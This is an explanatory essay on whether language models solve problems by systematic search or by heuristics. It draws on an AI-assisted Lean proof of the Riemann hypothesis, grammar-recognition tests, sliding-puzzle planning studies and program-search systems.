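On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released it as about 17 million lines of code, without a paper to explain them. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

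The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, if a polynomial of degree 100 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at each solution, there are at most 10 solutions, because the polynomial can have at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity.

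Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. A polynomial has a zero of high multiplicity where its derivatives are zero too, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in a comparable way. Alpöge had a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered the work toward a similar situation for the primes. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and to the idea of applying many in a row so that each lift served the same purpose as multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, Claude then proposed using $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge found this astonishing, and he says there were tens of such moments.

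Direct ideas are therefore prominent in the account of the discovery. Alpöge chose the setting, and Claude supplied the length of the chain and much of the final stretch. Checking was also essential, since no person could have verified 17 million lines by reading them. It is much harder to judge how much sampling and backtracking took place. The collaboration lasted months, but a finished proof doesn't show which approaches failed, and $\sqrt{X}$ might have been Claude's first idea or one it reached after many others failed. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees the proof as evidence that AI can "exhaustively work through open problems" once someone has formalized them. That description emphasizes search more than Alpöge's does.

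With a reliable checker, even a little search helps a great deal. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model's first attempt at each step is right 90% of the time. Without checking, the whole proof is right with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If a checker rejects bad steps and the model gets up to three independent attempts at each, every step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole proof about 95% of the time. Three attempts per step would almost never be enough if the model's chance of a good step were one in a million, so the proof depends on the heuristics that propose steps as much as on the search.

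This may be why progress has been so fast where answers are easy to check. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a mathematician, a model and a checker together can go far beyond stored answers, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does internally, since Alpöge narrowed the options and Lean filtered the results.

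### Is written reasoning systematic?

Puzzles with exact solutions show more clearly what a model does by itself, because researchers can compare its behavior with that of a proper search.

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. One rule might allow S to become A followed by B, and another might allow A to become the symbol t43. A model can answer yes once it finds one way to build the string, but to answer no it has to rule out every way. A string of 50 symbols can be divided repeatedly into pairs of parts in about $5 \times 10^{26}$ ways. A standard algorithm avoids most of this work by recording which grammar symbols can produce each of the string's 1,275 segments, but its running time still grows with the cube of the string's length.

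On short strings, some models did search. Given a string of five symbols, GPT-4.1 mini listed the four places where it could split, worked through them, and found a valid construction. But as strings got longer, the GPT-4.1 models increasingly stopped following the rules and guessed from irrelevant features, such as the length of the string. The amount of text they wrote peaked at roughly a tenth of the allowed length, on strings of no more than about a dozen symbols, and then fell when it should have kept growing. The amount of text written by the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini followed the same pattern. OpenAI hides their chains of thought, so the researchers could only infer that they had started guessing too. The best model, o3, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

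Petty and colleagues ran these tests in April 2025, and the models are now old. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as grammars became more complex, but o3 was again among the best models it tested. Neither result shows how current models handle long strings.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board. It has only 181,440 solvable positions, and none needs more than 31 moves, so a simple search program solves it almost instantly. The models got 50 puzzles and couldn't run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when its prompt included worked examples of a search similar to A*. With up to three more attempts and hints about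 its errors, it reached 68%, but its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

The researchers then gave the models a list of the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, and GPT-5 mini made about 47 legal moves on average to get about six moves closer to the goal. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to keep track of the rules.

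That conclusion is too strong, because this setup also took away the models' memory. At each turn, a model saw the current board and its previous move, but not the reasoning behind that move. A model with a sound 25-move plan would have had to work it out again at every turn. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness also restricts memory, though less severely, and this lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points. The models' failure to solve the puzzles in one go is better evidence that they weren't searching systematically.

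Newer models do far better. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used larger, four-by-four boards, some with blocked cells, whose shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves. Each model had to give a complete solution in a single response, without tools, and the prompt asked for the shortest solution.

| Model | Reached the goal | Found a shortest solution | Average extra moves when successful |
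|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |

The top three also solved every board that needed 50 or 60 moves, though they took 71 to 99 extra moves on average. So a year after the first study, some language models could now solve such puzzles unaided.

Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. If $h$ is the total distance the tiles still have to travel, the A* score $f = g + h$ stays the same when a move brings a tile closer and rises by two when a move takes it farther away. A* would therefore consider only positions reached by moving tiles closer, and it would always return a shortest solution. The models usually didn't return one, so they weren't carrying out anything like a complete A* search.

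The models may have solved the boards as many people do, by placing the tiles one at a time with a few memorized maneuvers. This method works on ordinary sliding puzzles and requires comparing few alternatives, though it takes more moves than necessary. The chosen boards also never require moving a tile away from its goal to make progress, and looking ahead helps most when such moves are needed.

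*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its puzzles involve arranging routes for a set of cars, and it measures difficulty by how many possibilities an exact solver visits before finding a solution. Models succeeded less often on puzzles that took the solver more search, while the number of cars made little consistent difference. This could happen if the models searched but stopped too soon. It could also happen if they simply followed the first moves that looked promising, because a puzzle takes a long search when those moves are wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to read the models' reasoning and count how many starting moves they tried and dropped.

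### Heuristics inside a larger search

The evidence favors the claim for whole systems. Schema and Frieder's agents both solved unfamiliar tasks by testing ideas and revising or discarding the ones that failed. These systems can also be retargeted far more widely than the Sokoban network, which could only push boxes onto targets. A single language model can take on a sliding puzzle, a grammar or a theorem when only the wording of the request changes. In ARC-AGI-3, it must also work out the goal.

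Heuristics may still generate every step inside such a system, however. One forward pass produces the next line of a proof, another flags that line as likely wrong, and a third proposes going back to an easier case. None of these has to compare plans internally. This is close to MacDermott's picture of many learned habits, but the habits here include trying, checking and backing up, so the whole system is doing search in the narrow sense, as Gillen would say. Their disagreement largely disappears for written reasoning that compares candidates, but it remains for a single forward pass and for fluent answers, such as the sliding-puzzle solutions, where nobody has seen any alternatives.

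The balance can also shift over time. SOAR, which also received an ARC Prize award in 2025, uses a language model to search for programs and then trains the model on its own searches. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Each round of training lets the model propose better programs at the start, so it should need fewer attempts on similar puzzles. This is amortized optimization again, and it makes the amount of visible search a poor measure of ability. A model that solves a hard problem with its first idea may have searched a great deal in training, and it could still need trial and error on a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule.
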